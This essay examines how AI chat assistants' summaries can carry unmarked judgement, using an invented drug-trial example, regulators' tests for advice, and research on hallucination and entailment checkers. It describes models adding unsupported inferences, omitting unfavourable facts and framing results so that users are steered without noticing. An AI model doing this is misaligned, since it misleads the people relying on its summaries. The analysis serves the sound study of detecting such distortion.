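# When AI Summaries Become Advice: Inserted Judgement, Detection and Intended Use

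## What a summary is and how AI systems write one

A summary is a shorter text that stands in for a longer one. The source is the longer text or set of texts, such as a medical study, a contract, a patient's record, a few hundred customer reviews or a week of news. People who ask for a summary expect the source's content in less space, and often intend to act on the summary without reading the source.

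General-purpose AI systems, such as chat assistants, have no single declared task, but summarising is one of their common uses. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 31% of American workers said in March 2026 that they had used AI on the job "to interpret, translate or summarize information". The survey grouped those three tasks together, so the share who used AI to summarise is at most 31%. People also read AI summaries they didn't ask for. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a report on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that six in ten Americans read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

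### Why shortening forces choices

In *Automatic summarising*, the computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones (1998) defined a summary as a text reduced "by selection and/or generalisation on what is important in the source". The writer therefore has to decide what to leave out and how broad a statement to put in place of several particular ones. Both decisions depend on what counts as important, which varies with who will read the summary, in what situation and for what purpose. For this reason, Sparck Jones called the general-purpose summary an "ignis fatuus", a will-o'-the-wisp. Someone who types "summarise this" into a chat assistant usually hasn't specified the reader, situation or purpose, so the output rests on unstated defaults.

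In *Macrorules for Summarizing Texts*, the psychologists Brown and Day (1983) divided summarizing into six rules. The first two are to delete trivial material and repeated material. The next two are to replace a list of items with a general term, such as "pets" for cats, dogs and goldfish, and to replace a series of actions with a broader one, such as "John went to London" for leaving the house, going to the station and buying a ticket. The last two are to keep a paragraph's topic sentence if it has one and to write one if it doesn't.

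Brown and Day then asked 67 school pupils and college students to summarise two texts of about 500 words, once at whatever length they liked and once in 60 words. Ten-year-olds deleted as well as the college students did, but invention came much later. The youngest pupils hardly ever managed it, and college students did so on only half the occasions that called for it. Under the word limit, participants used category words more efficiently, and the college students relied less on the author's topic sentences. Brown and Day attributed this to mature writers merging several paragraphs and putting the gist in their own words when they are short of space. If so, a tighter limit moves a skilled summary further from the author's wording and brings in more of the summariser's own judgement.

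Even a writer who keeps all the facts in the source has to decide what order to put them in and how to word them. Readers tend to take whatever comes first as the main point, and most facts can be described accurately in more than one way.

### Copying sentences and writing new ones

Researchers divide automatic summaries into two types. In extractive summarisation, as *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) describes it, software selects or rearranges words already in the source. Abstractive summarisation produces new text.

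For decades most practical systems were extractive. As Sparck Jones described them, they picked out key sentences by some mix of word statistics, position in the document and cue words (a phrase such as "in conclusion" is a typical cue), and copied them. If a chosen sentence contained a "they" or an "it" that referred to something earlier, the program might copy the preceding sentence as well. The results read badly because sentences taken out of context do not join up, and Sparck Jones thought they gave only a vague idea of the original. A reader could find every sentence of an extract in the source, but the extract could still omit something important, such as the side effects in a drug trial.

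Abstractive summaries became good when language models did. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) traces the change to the transformer, the neural network design behind today's chat assistants, which made fluent summaries possible "beyond simple sentence extraction". Chat assistants write abstractive summaries by default, though they may copy a phrase or a sentence. These summaries are harder to check than extracts because a reader can't find a reworded sentence by searching the source, and has to judge whether it follows from the original text.

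### How a language model writes a summary

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of human writing, so that it can predict which words are likely to come next. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) gives the standard name for this stage, pre-training. To produce a summary, the system takes the source and the user's request as one long input. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the lengthened text until it draws a marker that means "stop". If x is the input and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the summary, the probability of the whole summary is

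P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Each factor depends on both the source, which is part of x, and what the model learned in pre-training, and the formula has no term that separates the two. Suppose a source reports a trial of a painkiller but doesn't explain how the drug works. Once the summary has reached "the drug eased pain by", the words "reducing inflammation" are still a likely continuation, because so many texts about painkillers contain them. Many current systems write out their reasoning before they answer and can use it to check a draft against the source, but they generate that reasoning by the same procedure.

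Pre-training alone produces a poor assistant because the model will reproduce whatever patterns were in its data, including harmful ones. The most common remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Hired annotators compare several outputs for the same request and rank them. Developers pool the rankings and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much people would like a given output. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. Some newer methods skip the reward model but still train on human comparisons. In the basic procedure, developers train on the rankings but not on the annotators' reasons for them.

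That matters for summaries because annotators can see some qualities much more easily than others. They can quickly tell which of two summaries reads better, but to find one unsupported clause they have to check the source. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias", a preference for fluent wrong answers, among the common errors in preference data, along with a bias towards longer answers because they look more helpful. *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes the stronger argument that annotators' choices reward confidence and penalise restraint, so models come to assert things by default. Reward models can have similar biases. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), they may overrate length, bullet points, jargon and broad statements that cover many points superficially. It is a reasonable guess that the same pressure favours a summary with a clear takeaway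 over one that stops at the figures, since the takeaway sounds more useful.

How much this distorts summaries in practice is less certain. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare human summaries with those of five models from early 2026. The annotators scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and also ranked the summaries overall. On coherence, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat the human writers by 0.13 to 0.25 points. On informativeness and on faithfulness (whether the source supports everything in the summary), the human writers led all five models by 0.17 to 0.51 points. The human writers also won between 66% and 90% of the overall comparisons, so better flow did not decide the overall result. Liu and colleagues suspect that it did in earlier studies, where annotators gave only an overall preference and often judged model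 summaries as good as human ones or better. Scoring faithfulness separately may have made these annotators look for faults they would otherwise have overlooked. If so, the bias depends a good deal on what developers ask annotators to judge, and developers can reduce it. The textbook's suggested remedies are fact-checking and expert annotators.

### A back-pain trial in six versions

The example that follows is invented, and later sections return to it. The source is a short report of a drug trial:

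Researchers gave a drug to 120 adults with chronic back pain and a placebo (a dummy pill) to 120 others. After 12 weeks, 54 people on the drug and 42 on placebo reported less pain than at the start. The rest reported no reduction. Nine people on the drug and two on placebo stopped because of side effects.

The report contains nothing on how the drug works and no comparison with other drugs. Here are six ways to summarise it.

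| Version | Wording | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A | "After 12 weeks, 54 of 120 people on the drug and 42 of 120 on placebo reported less pain. Nine and two stopped because of side effects." | Nothing: a plain restatement |
| B | As A, with the addition that the drug works "by reducing inflammation" | Adds a cause |
| C | "The drug relieves chronic back pain." | Widens the claim |
| D | "45% improved", or "55% got no relief" | Describes one result in two true ways |
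| E | As A, without its second sentence | Omits the side effects |
| F | "The drug is worth trying before stronger drugs." | Recommends |

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39% of American physicians said they used AI for summaries of medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024.

The phrase "by reducing inflammation" in Version B is an added inference, a statement that the writer concluded from the source or from background knowledge but that the source does not make. It may well be true of the drug, but it makes the result seem better supported than it is, because an effect is easier to believe when it comes with an explanation.

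Version C, "The drug relieves chronic back pain", is a widened claim because it omits the trial's limits of 240 people and 12 weeks. It also omits the placebo group. In the trial, 45% of people on the drug reported less pain, compared with 35% on placebo, a difference of ten people in every hundred. Even that difference is uncertain, because if the drug did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in roughly one such trial in nine.

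The two wordings in D accurately describe the same 120 people, of whom 54 reported less pain and 66 did not. Yet a patient might accept the drug after reading one and decline it after reading the other. This is framing, the use of selection, order or wording to favour one reading of the facts. Version E also contains no false or doubtful sentences, so it would pass a test of faithfulness. But a reader deciding whether to take the drug would not learn that nine people stopped taking it because of side effects, compared with two on placebo.

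Only version F openly recommends anything. For a patient or doctor choosing a treatment, it is advice. The source does not support the recommendation, and a reader might mistake it for the researchers' own conclusion. But the words "worth trying" are visibly a judgement, so the reader can ask what it is based on. Versions B to E could lead the same person to the same choice without any sentence that looks like a recommendation. B is the clearest example of an unmarked judgement, which is an evaluation, inference or recommendation that a summary adds to its source with no sign that it is an addition.

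Most people could probably detect the judgements in versions B to E if they had the source alongside and enough time, but few readers have the source. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that across 27 countries and territories, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original. These self-reported figures suggest that fewer than half of the people who use chatbots for news regularly see the source. Nothing in version E would show a reader without the source that the side effects had been left out.

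The other question is whether researchers can measure such judgements. In B and C, they can check the summary against the source and find a sentence it doesn't support. D and E contain no such sentence, so researchers have to start from a view of what a fair summary of the trial would have included, or from what readers go on to decide.

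## When information becomes advice

Version F of the back-pain summary, "The drug is worth trying before stronger drugs", is a recommendation because it favours one course of action over others. A recommendation becomes advice when someone addresses it to a person who has a decision to make. A chat assistant that gives version F to a patient with back pain is therefore giving advice, while a lecturer who reads it to a class of chemists is recommending the drug without advising anyone.

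People also use sentences that resemble advice to tell, explain or warn. Telling passes on a fact, such as that nine people on the drug stopped because of side effects. Explaining gives a cause or a mechanism. Warning points out a possible harm. It comes closest to advice, because hearing that a drug can cause stomach bleeding gives the listener a reason not to take it, but the listener still has to weigh that risk against the pain the drug would relieve. An adviser does at least some of the weighing and passes on the result. For example, "The contract renews automatically on 1 March" is a fact that also warns someone who wants to leave, while "Cancel before 1 March" is advice.

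Philosophers disagree about what kind of act advising is. Some group it with commands. "Book the early train" has the grammar of an order, but the adviser's authority comes from knowing what is good for the traveller, not from rank. Others group it with assertions, as a claim that bears on the listener's decision. On a third account, an adviser invites the listener to trust the adviser's judgement, and the listener can accept or refuse. This account best explains why an unmarked judgement is a problem. People who ask for a summary trust the summariser to report what the source contains, but they haven't agreed to trust its view of what they should do. If they can't see that the summary contains such a view, they can't refuse it.

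### Recommending without "should"

The philosopher Paul Grice used the term implicature for what people convey without stating it, and explained how they do this. He assumed that people normally cooperate in conversation. They give as much information as the purpose calls for and no more, say only what they have grounds to believe, keep to the point and speak clearly. When a remark taken literally doesn't meet these expectations, listeners work out what else the speaker must have meant.

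In one of Grice's examples, a driver tells a passer-by that his car has run out of petrol, and the passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say that the garage is open or sells petrol, but the reply would be pointless otherwise, so the driver infers both. The reply also works as a recommendation to try the garage, although the passer-by only says where it is.

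Leaving something out can have the same effect. Grice also imagined a teacher whose reference for a philosophy job says only that the candidate's English is excellent and attendance regular. The reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy, since the teacher must have known more and chose not to write it. Someone who reads version E, which leaves out the side effects, can similarly conclude that they probably didn't matter, since a summary of a drug trial would surely mention them if they did.

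Version C, "The drug relieves chronic back pain", is a statement about a drug. But suppose a patient writes, "I've had back pain for years, can you summarise this trial?" The patient will assume that the assistant considered their back pain and would have mentioned any serious reason not to take the drug. On those assumptions, version C amounts to "this could help you".

Grice's theory can be applied to a language model's output because readers interpret it as they would a helpful person's reply. Grice was describing speakers who intend their listeners to draw these conclusions, and a model may have no such intentions, but readers draw them anyway and can come away with a recommendation even if none was intended.

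Speakers can also cancel an implicature. The passer-by could add, "but I don't know if it's open". A summariser could add that nine people stopped taking the drug and that the trial can't show whether it would suit this patient. A standard "not medical advice" notice under every answer probably cancels much less, because it doesn't mention the particular conclusion the reader is about to draw.

### How financial regulators draw the line

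Financial regulators have had to turn these distinctions into workable tests, because firms usually need permission to advise on investments but not to publish facts about them. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) grants that permission. Under its guidance in *PERG 8.28 Advice or information*, advice needs "an element of opinion on the part of the adviser", while information consists of facts or figures. A fact does not become advice merely because a customer uses it to decide. It can become advice if the firm adds a comment or value judgement on what it means for the customer's decision. Facts can also become advice, even if the text contains no opinion, when the firm selects them by a process that involves a value judgement, so that they tend to influence the decision.

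According to the FCA, material that is often just information includes share prices, company news, explanations of an investment's terms, comparisons of the risks and benefits of two investments, and league tables based on published criteria. But circumstances can give such material "the force of a recommendation". An alert that a share has reached a certain price is information, unless the firm offered the alert on the basis that this price makes it a good time to buy. News of directors' share dealings becomes advice if the firm offers it with the opinion that investors would do well to copy the directors. The FCA's other example is information given "on a selected, rather than balanced, basis" that would tend to influence the recipient. Version E would fit that description if the trial were an investment report and the side effects were its losses.

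In doubtful cases, the FCA asks whether an impartial observer would conclude that the customer could reasonably have understood the communication as advice. The observer considers the context, the timing and the exchanges between the firm and the customer. Any significant evaluation or persuasion is likely to be enough, even if the firm never says "buy". A statement can still be advice if it leaves the choice to the customer, as in "this investment is a very good buy but it is your decision".

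Whether a response is advice also depends on the customer's question. If an investor asks for a recommendation, the FCA is likely to treat any response as advice. If the investor asks for a fact and gets only that fact, the answer may be just information. It then matters whether the firm makes clear that it does not give advice, and whether it runs an advisory business. In one worked example, the FCA finds no advice on a website that describes investment strategies without bias, lists products without comment and has no interactive features.

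European Union law takes a narrower approach and regulates investment advice only when it is a "personal recommendation". ESMA's *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023) is non-binding guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority on the EU's main investment law. It sets out five tests, and a service has to meet all of them to count as investment advice:

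1. The firm makes a recommendation, openly or by implication.
2. The recommendation concerns transactions in particular financial instruments, such as buying, holding or selling a named share.
3. The firm presents it as suitable for the person, or bases it on that person's circumstances.
4. The firm does not issue it exclusively to the public.
5. The person receives it as an actual or potential investor, or as an investor's agent.

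A firm can make a recommendation simply by emphasising one product. ESMA's examples are a firm that describes one preselected product as "best in class" and presents its awards and ratings, and a firm that highlights one of several products with the phrase "people like you tend to buy this product". ESMA is more cautious than the FCA about comparisons. It treats a comparison of types of investment as information, but considers that a comparison of specific products could amount to a recommendation. A suggestion not to buy can count as advice, as can a suggestion that is free, unsuitable or made by an automated system. General advice to prefer bonds to shares normally falls outside the definition because it does not identify a particular investment.

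ESMA's treatment of price comparison websites is useful for thinking about summaries. If a site lists the products that have the features its clients chose, it probably isn't recommending anything, because the clients have judged what matters. Someone who asks a chat assistant to summarise the information on five pension funds usually leaves that judgement to the assistant.

ESMA gives disclaimers little weight. If a firm writes that a product would suit a client's needs, adding that this is not advice is unlikely to stop regulators from classifying the statement as advice. A firm also can't avoid that classification by declaring that it ignores what it knows about a client, if the client could reasonably expect it to use that knowledge. By the same reasoning, if a chat assistant remembers a user's salary and debts, its summary of a fund brochure could hardly be presented as written for a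 general reader. The summary would still have to meet the other tests before EU law treated it as investment advice.

The U.S. Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines advisers very broadly, as people who are paid to advise others on securities, in person or in writing, or who regularly issue reports on securities for pay. It exempts the publishers of genuine newspapers, news magazines and financial publications with a general and regular circulation. The Securities and Exchange Commission had barred Lowe, who published investment newsletters, from associating with any investment adviser. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the exemption covered his newsletters.

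The Court held that it did. The newsletters were genuine because they contained disinterested commentary and did not promote securities in which the publishers had an interest. They were on general sale, with no sign that the publishers had timed them to particular market events. They were also impersonal, since they offered no advice fitted to any subscriber's portfolio or needs. The Court accepted that a publication could give advice about specific securities and still qualify. It thought Congress had wanted to regulate the personal relationship between adviser and client. Three justices rejected this reading. They considered Lowe an investment adviser, and agreed with the result only because stopping the newsletters altogether would have violated the First Amendment.

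A chat assistant's summary doesn't fit easily on either side of this line. Even if the source is a newsletter that anyone can buy, the assistant writes the summary for one person, when that person asks, and perhaps with knowledge of their savings. The exemption can cover a website, according to the official comment on a state securities bill before the Maine Legislature, but only if the site is genuine and has a general and regular circulation. A summary written once for one reader has no circulation. *Lowe* also leaves open the separate question of whether the company behind the assistant is in the business of advising on securities.

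### Chat assistants and "targeted support"

In its March 2026 report on the limits of its remit, the FCA said that people who use general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT or Claude for financial decisions "aren't receiving regulated advice". They therefore have no access to the Financial Ombudsman, which settles complaints, or to the scheme that compensates customers of failed firms. A language model that a firm deploys specifically to give financial advice probably falls within the FCA's remit.

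This is hard to reconcile with the test of what a customer could reasonably understand, since a customer might take the same sentence as advice from either system. In August 2026 the solicitor Fatchett argued in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". Part of the answer may be that advice is regulated only if it meets further legal conditions, such as the adviser acting by way of business. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, recommended that the regulator examine several questions within three to six months, including how that requirement applies to general-purpose tools and how the boundary between advice and lesser forms of help works in a conversation. In October, EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reported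 that the FCA was incorporating six of the review's recommendations into its existing work and pressing AI providers to make the limits of chatbot guidance clearer.

Many users overestimate how well they are protected when AI gives them financial information. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a July 2026 survey of 666 people in Britain aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. Of these, 44% wrongly believed that regulation covers AI-generated financial information, and 32% wrongly expected compensation or help from the ombudsman if AI advice went wrong. The survey also found that 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI output, so an implied recommendation in a summary might be the only advice they get.

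Since April 2026 British firms have also been able to offer "targeted support", which falls between information and individual advice. According to the FCA's *Supporting consumers’ pensions and investment decisions*, it lets firms make suggestions designed for groups of consumers with common characteristics. Under the process described in A&O Shearman's *Cheat sheet—FCA’s new targeted support regime summary* (2025), a firm identifies a situation in which people could use help, defines groups of people in that situation, prepares a suggestion for each group, and checks that a customer belongs to the group before delivering it. One group might be people who hold large cash savings and no investments. According to the FCA's *Targeted support*, the firm does not have to assess whether the suggestion suits each individual, but it can't ignore information that the suggestion may be unsuitable.

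Mills contrasted this with general-purpose AI, whose output may draw on a person's own prompts, data and circumstances. A bank that offers a standard suggestion to a large group must follow the targeted support rules, but a chat assistant can give one person a much more tailored suggestion outside those rules. The bank's customer knows they are getting a suggestion, whereas someone who asked an assistant to summarise a pension statement may not realise they are getting one.

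### The line in law: "could" and "should"

Court staff in the United States face a similar problem because they have to help people who come without a lawyer but may not practise law. A desk card from the Illinois Supreme Court (2025) defines legal information as general, neutral and objective facts about the law and the legal process, and legal advice as guidance on someone's rights and obligations in light of their circumstances. It suggests a "should versus could" test, under which staff who are asked "What should I do?" can still respond with information, such as what the person could do. *Legal advice vs. legal information*, a public guide from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), makes much the same distinction. Information covers the rules and the person's options, while advice is a strategy for getting the best outcome.

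Other definitions are broader. *Giving Legal Advice Versus Providing Legal Information* (Mann and Calhoun, 2025), a presentation for court personnel in Arkansas, describes legal advice as interpreting the law or court procedures, recommending a specific course of action, or applying the law to an individual. If interpretation alone is enough, a summary of a statute could count as legal advice even if it favours no action, as in "This section means that tenants can leave with 30 days' notice." Wisconsin's rule on the practice of law, quoted in *Guidance on Not Providing Legal Advice* (2022), is narrower. Under that rule, the person must apply legal principles and judgement to someone else's circumstances or objectives, within a client relationship of trust or reliance, and in a way that requires a lawyer's training.

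No definition has settled where information becomes advice. *Legal information vs. legal advice*, a retrospective on the 25 years since a 1995 article on the distinction, recalls that appellate judges had universally declined to define the practice of law and decided case by case. Court clerks could not be expected to define it at the counter if judges couldn't. The "could" test is easier to apply, but a clerk who lists one option out of four has said only what the person could do and has still steered them. Checking whether the selection is balanced, as the FCA does, would catch this, so the two tests work better together.

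### Three conditions for unnoticed advice

Most of these tests exist to decide who needs a licence, as do many of the rules for medical software that recommends treatments. Whether a reader has received advice without noticing is a different question. A summary becomes unnoticed advice when it meets three conditions together:

- It favours an action more than its source does.
- The user did not ask for a recommendation.
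- Nothing marks the extra support for the action as an addition.

The financial tests have no real counterpart to the comparison with the source, because a financial adviser doesn't claim to be restating a single text. In this comparison, a summary favours an action more than its source does if someone who reads only the summary would see a stronger case for that action than someone with the same aims who reads the whole source. Waiting and doing nothing also count as actions. An addition is marked if the reader can tell that it comes from the summariser, for instance because it begins "The trial did not test this, but". Version F is only half marked, because readers can see the judgement but can't tell whose it is.

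Suppose a user pastes in a contract and asks, "Should I sign this?" Any reply will be advice, but the user will recognise it as advice because they asked for it. This matches the FCA's view that any response to a request for a recommendation is likely to be advice. The user can still be misled about what the advice is based on. If the assistant replies that the contract is standard and has a 30-day exit clause, the exit clause is in the contract, but "standard" is the assistant's own comparison with other contracts. The assistant still has to show which is which. The case is harder if the user writes only "summarise this" but mentioned an hour earlier that they have to sign by Friday. They haven't asked for help with the decision, so a summary that leans towards signing would still meet all three conditions.

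Some sources contain recommendations. If a clinical guideline says that doctors should offer exercise before any drug, a summary that repeats this favours exercise no more than the guideline does. Ideally, the summary keeps the words "the guideline recommends", so that the reader knows whose view it is. But if the guideline says "consider exercise" and the summary says "start with exercise", the recommendation has become stronger, and part of it now comes from the summariser. Leaving the recommendation out is also a change, because the reader then sees less reason to exercise than the guideline gives.

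A list of "key takeaways" is less clear-cut. A user who asks for one wants the summariser to judge what is important, and the heading shows that somebody has made a selection. But the user hasn't asked for a judgement about what to do, and the heading doesn't indicate that the list contains one. For the back-pain trial, fair takeaways would be how many patients reported less pain and how many stopped taking the drug. If the list included "Ask your doctor about this drug", readers would probably assume that the advice came from the researchers and not notice that the summariser had added it.

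If a patient asked simply for a summary of the trial, version E, which leaves out the side effects, meets all three conditions. The source gives a reason to take the drug and a reason to hesitate, and version E keeps only the first. The patient didn't ask for a one-sided account, and nothing shows that a sentence is missing. It doesn't matter whether the system dropped the sentence because of a learned preference for good news or because it ran out of space. But if the patient asked only how many people had reported less pain, version E would be a complete answer and not advice. So nobody can classify a summary as advice or information without knowing what the user asked for.

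One could object that on this account every summary contains advice, because every summariser has to decide what is important. Including a fact implies that it matters to the reader, and if the reader has a decision to make, that already seems to be a comment on the decision. The FCA's guidance might appear to support this objection, since it treats a selection that involves a value judgement as possible advice.

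The objection treats judging whether a fact is relevant to a question as the same as judging whether it supports a particular answer. The pain results and the side effects are both relevant to whether a patient should take the drug, but they support opposite answers. A summariser who includes both has judged what matters to the decision without favouring either choice. The FCA's wording allows for this, because its test is whether the selection would tend to influence the decision, and it contrasts a selected account with a balanced one.

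Reversing a result can often show whether a summariser selects facts by relevance or by the answer they support. Suppose two people on the drug and nine on placebo had stopped because of side effects, instead of nine on the drug and two on placebo. A summariser who selects by relevance would include the numbers in both cases or leave them out of both. One who would include them only when they made the drug look good is selecting by the answer they support. Anyone can test an AI system this way by editing the source and asking for the summary again, but they would need to repeat the test several times because the same request can produce different summaries.

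The reply has a limit, because somebody also has to choose the question. A summary of whether the drug beat the placebo can be balanced on that point and still leave out the side effects, which belong to a different question. That omission is reasonable if the patient chose the question. But if the patient typed only "summarise this", the system chose it, and a balanced answer to the wrong question can push the patient towards the drug just as version E does.

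## Faithfulness and inferences added to a summary

A summary is faithful if its source supports everything in it, and factually accurate if everything in it is true. The two usually go together because most sources are mostly right, but a summary can be one without the other. Suppose the back-pain report says that 54 people on the drug reported less pain, but this is a misprint and the researchers' own records show 45. A summary that repeats the 54 is faithful but inaccurate. Suppose also that the drug reduces inflammation, which the report never mentions. A summary that adds this is unfaithful, even though the claim is true.

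| | True of the world | False |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports it | "Nine people on the drug stopped because of side effects." | "54 people on the drug reported less pain." |
| The source does not support it | "The drug works by reducing inflammation." | "The drug works by numbing the spine." |

A summariser who has only the report can't know about the misprint, so it would be unfair to mark the summary down for repeating it. The statement about inflammation is harder to judge because it is correct, but a reader of the summary would wrongly believe that the trial had shown something about how the drug works.

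### Misusing the source and going beyond it

Researchers usually call unfaithful content a hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divided hallucinations into two types, and later work has largely kept its terms. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the source, while an extrinsic one adds material that is not there. One example in the paper uses a news article about Zac Goldsmith, who had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and was likely to face Sadiq Khan as his main rival. One system called Khan a "former London mayor", which is intrinsic because it joined a name and an office that both appear in the article. Another renamed the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because the name Nigel does not appear in the article.

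The common shorthand for this distinction, contradicting the source versus adding to it, is only approximate. The Khan example doesn't contradict the article, which left open whether Khan had ever been mayor.

Maynez and colleagues did not count paraphrases, or anything a reader could infer from the document, as hallucinations. This exemption is harmless for arithmetic, such as turning 54 out of 120 into 45%, but people disagree about what else follows from a text. An article might mention Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting the two. A journalist who wrote "President Obama" in a summary of it would have produced an intrinsic hallucination by these rules, although hardly any reader would object.

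Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four by the software of the day and one by the BBC's journalists. Three trained annotators compared every summary with its article. All three marked at least one of the same words as a hallucination in 73% to 79% of the software's summaries and in 77% of the journalists'. The journalists had written their sentences to open the article, and often included true details that the rest of the article didn't repeat. Intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent what the article says, appeared in 7% of the journalists' sentences and 17% to 20% of the software's.

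The annotators checked the software's hallucinations against Wikipedia and Google and found that more than 90% of the extrinsic ones were false. Those systems are long obsolete, but the result about the journalists is still relevant because it shows that counting unsupported content can give a well-informed writer a similar score to a program that makes things up.

### How an entailment checker works

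Software can test faithfulness by testing for entailment. In logic, a text entails a claim if the claim can't be false when the text is true. Checkers learn from examples that people have labelled, so in practice they use a looser standard, closer to what a sensible reader would conclude. A typical checker has three steps:

1. It splits the summary into claims that each carry one piece of information, and rewrites them so that they make sense alone. "They stopped" becomes "Nine people on the drug stopped".
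2. It compares each claim with the source and estimates the probability that the source entails it. The alternatives are that the source contradicts the claim, or is neutral because it doesn't settle the matter.
3. It combines the results into one score.

If eᵢ is the probability that the source entails claim i, t is a threshold such as 0.5, and the summary has n claims, then the usual score is

score = (number of claims with eᵢ ≥ t) / n.

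A stricter rule fails the whole summary if any eᵢ falls below t. The choice between this rule and averaging matters most for long summaries. One invented claim among forty lowers an averaged score by 2.5%, but fails the summary under the strict rule. Both rules give an invented date the same weight as an invented claim about the patient's main reason for taking a drug.

Claim-splitting checkers differ in ways that matter for hidden advice. Liu and colleagues, who compared human writers with five models of early 2026, also ran four of these checkers. SAFE discards claims irrelevant to the request. VeriScore discards opinions, metaphors and hypothetical statements before scoring, because nobody can verify them.

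Here is what a checker could do with the back-pain summaries, given only the trial report.

| Version | Claims | Claims the source supports | Can a checker catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, adds "by reducing inflammation" | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| C, "The drug relieves chronic back pain" | 1 | 0 or 1 | Only if it is strict |
| D, "45% improved" or "55% got no relief" | 1 | 1 | No |
| E, leaves out the side effects | 2 | 2 | No |
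| F, "worth trying before stronger drugs" | 1, or none | 0 | Yes, unless it discards opinions |

These tools work best on version B. Four of its claims restate the trial and the fifth has no support, so the checker can point to the exact unsupported words. For version C, the checker must determine whether a result in 240 people entails a general statement about the drug. A lenient checker may match "reported less pain" with "relieves pain" and accept the claim, and researchers have had to build separate tests for such widened claims. A checker that keeps version F will flag it because the report contains no comparison with stronger drugs, but one that filters out opinions may discard "worth trying" and have nothing left to score.

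Versions D and E would pass even with a perfect classifier. Both percentages in D can be calculated from the source. Version E only drops a supported claim from a fully supported summary, so its score stays at 100%. Under the strict rule, deleting a claim can turn a fail into a pass but never a pass into a fail. To catch version E, someone would have to list the facts that belong in the summary, and a checker would have to search the summary for each one.

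Entailment still measures faithfulness better than older scores based on word overlap. In a study by Maynez and colleagues, an entailment score had a correlation of 0.43 with annotators' judgements of faithfulness, where 1 is perfect agreement. Scores that count words shared with a reference summary had correlations of 0.16 to 0.20. Choosing the most strongly entailed of four candidate summaries also raised the share of fully faithful ones from 27% to nearly 32%. However, the researchers warned that a summary can easily score well by copying the document's first sentence, which the document always entails.

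### Circumstantial inference

As models improved, their additions became more plausible. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) introduced the term "circumstantial inference" for a statement that a model infers from circumstantial rather than direct evidence in a conversation. In one example, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late and asks her to pick up Johnny. She can't, and it is Greg's day for the kindergarten run. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son", which is the obvious reading, but nobody in the conversation had said so.

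In another example, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary described Peyton as Cameron's daughter. Ferracane and colleagues consider this inference plausible, but Cameron could just as well call a wife "honey."

Ferracane and colleagues explain these added inferences using Grice's idea that cooperative speakers leave out what they both already know. A summariser who wasn't part of the conversation has to guess what was left out or leave the gaps. They argue that such guesses may be reasonable in everyday chat and that their importance depends on the setting. If a model summarises a doctor and patient's discussion of blood sugar and adds that the patient has diabetes, the guess could affect treatment.

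The study used two collections of short conversations: sample text chats written by linguists, and natural spoken dialogue. The two language models were GPT-4, in a version from June 2023, and Alpaca-13B, a much smaller open model. Two professional fact-checkers marked every unsupported stretch of text, and a linguist on the research team then sorted the errors by type. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one error. All the older systems had higher rates, but earlier research had found a rate of under 5% when a GPT model summarised news. Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the errors by the two language models, and 1% of those by BART, an older system trained specifically to summarise.

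Detectors did badly on summaries by the two language models. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries that a detector catches and the share of sound ones that it passes, so guessing scores 50%. Four established checkers scored between 40% and 50%. Asking ChatGPT whether the summary was consistent with the conversation scored 60% to 62%, compared with 72% to 73% on summaries by the older systems. The best method scored 70%. It gave ChatGPT a separate prompt for each type of error, including circumstantial inference, and then had it rate how well the conversation supported each suspect phrase. This method was still poor at locating errors, scoring 33 on a scale where 100 means picking out the same words as the human annotators.

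These rates come from two models that are more than three years old, so the 23% figure does not show how often a current assistant does this. The general pattern probably still holds, because when a model makes fewer crude mistakes, the errors that remain are ones that sound right, and detectors miss them.

The evidence for newer models is indirect. Liu and colleagues used their four checkers to test summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 against the source alone. The average score was between 0.72 and 0.80, depending on the model and the type of text, so the checkers rated roughly a fifth to a quarter of the content as unsupported. Some of those ratings must be wrong, and the figure can't be compared with GPT-4's 23%, which is a share of whole summaries. The texts also included no conversations.

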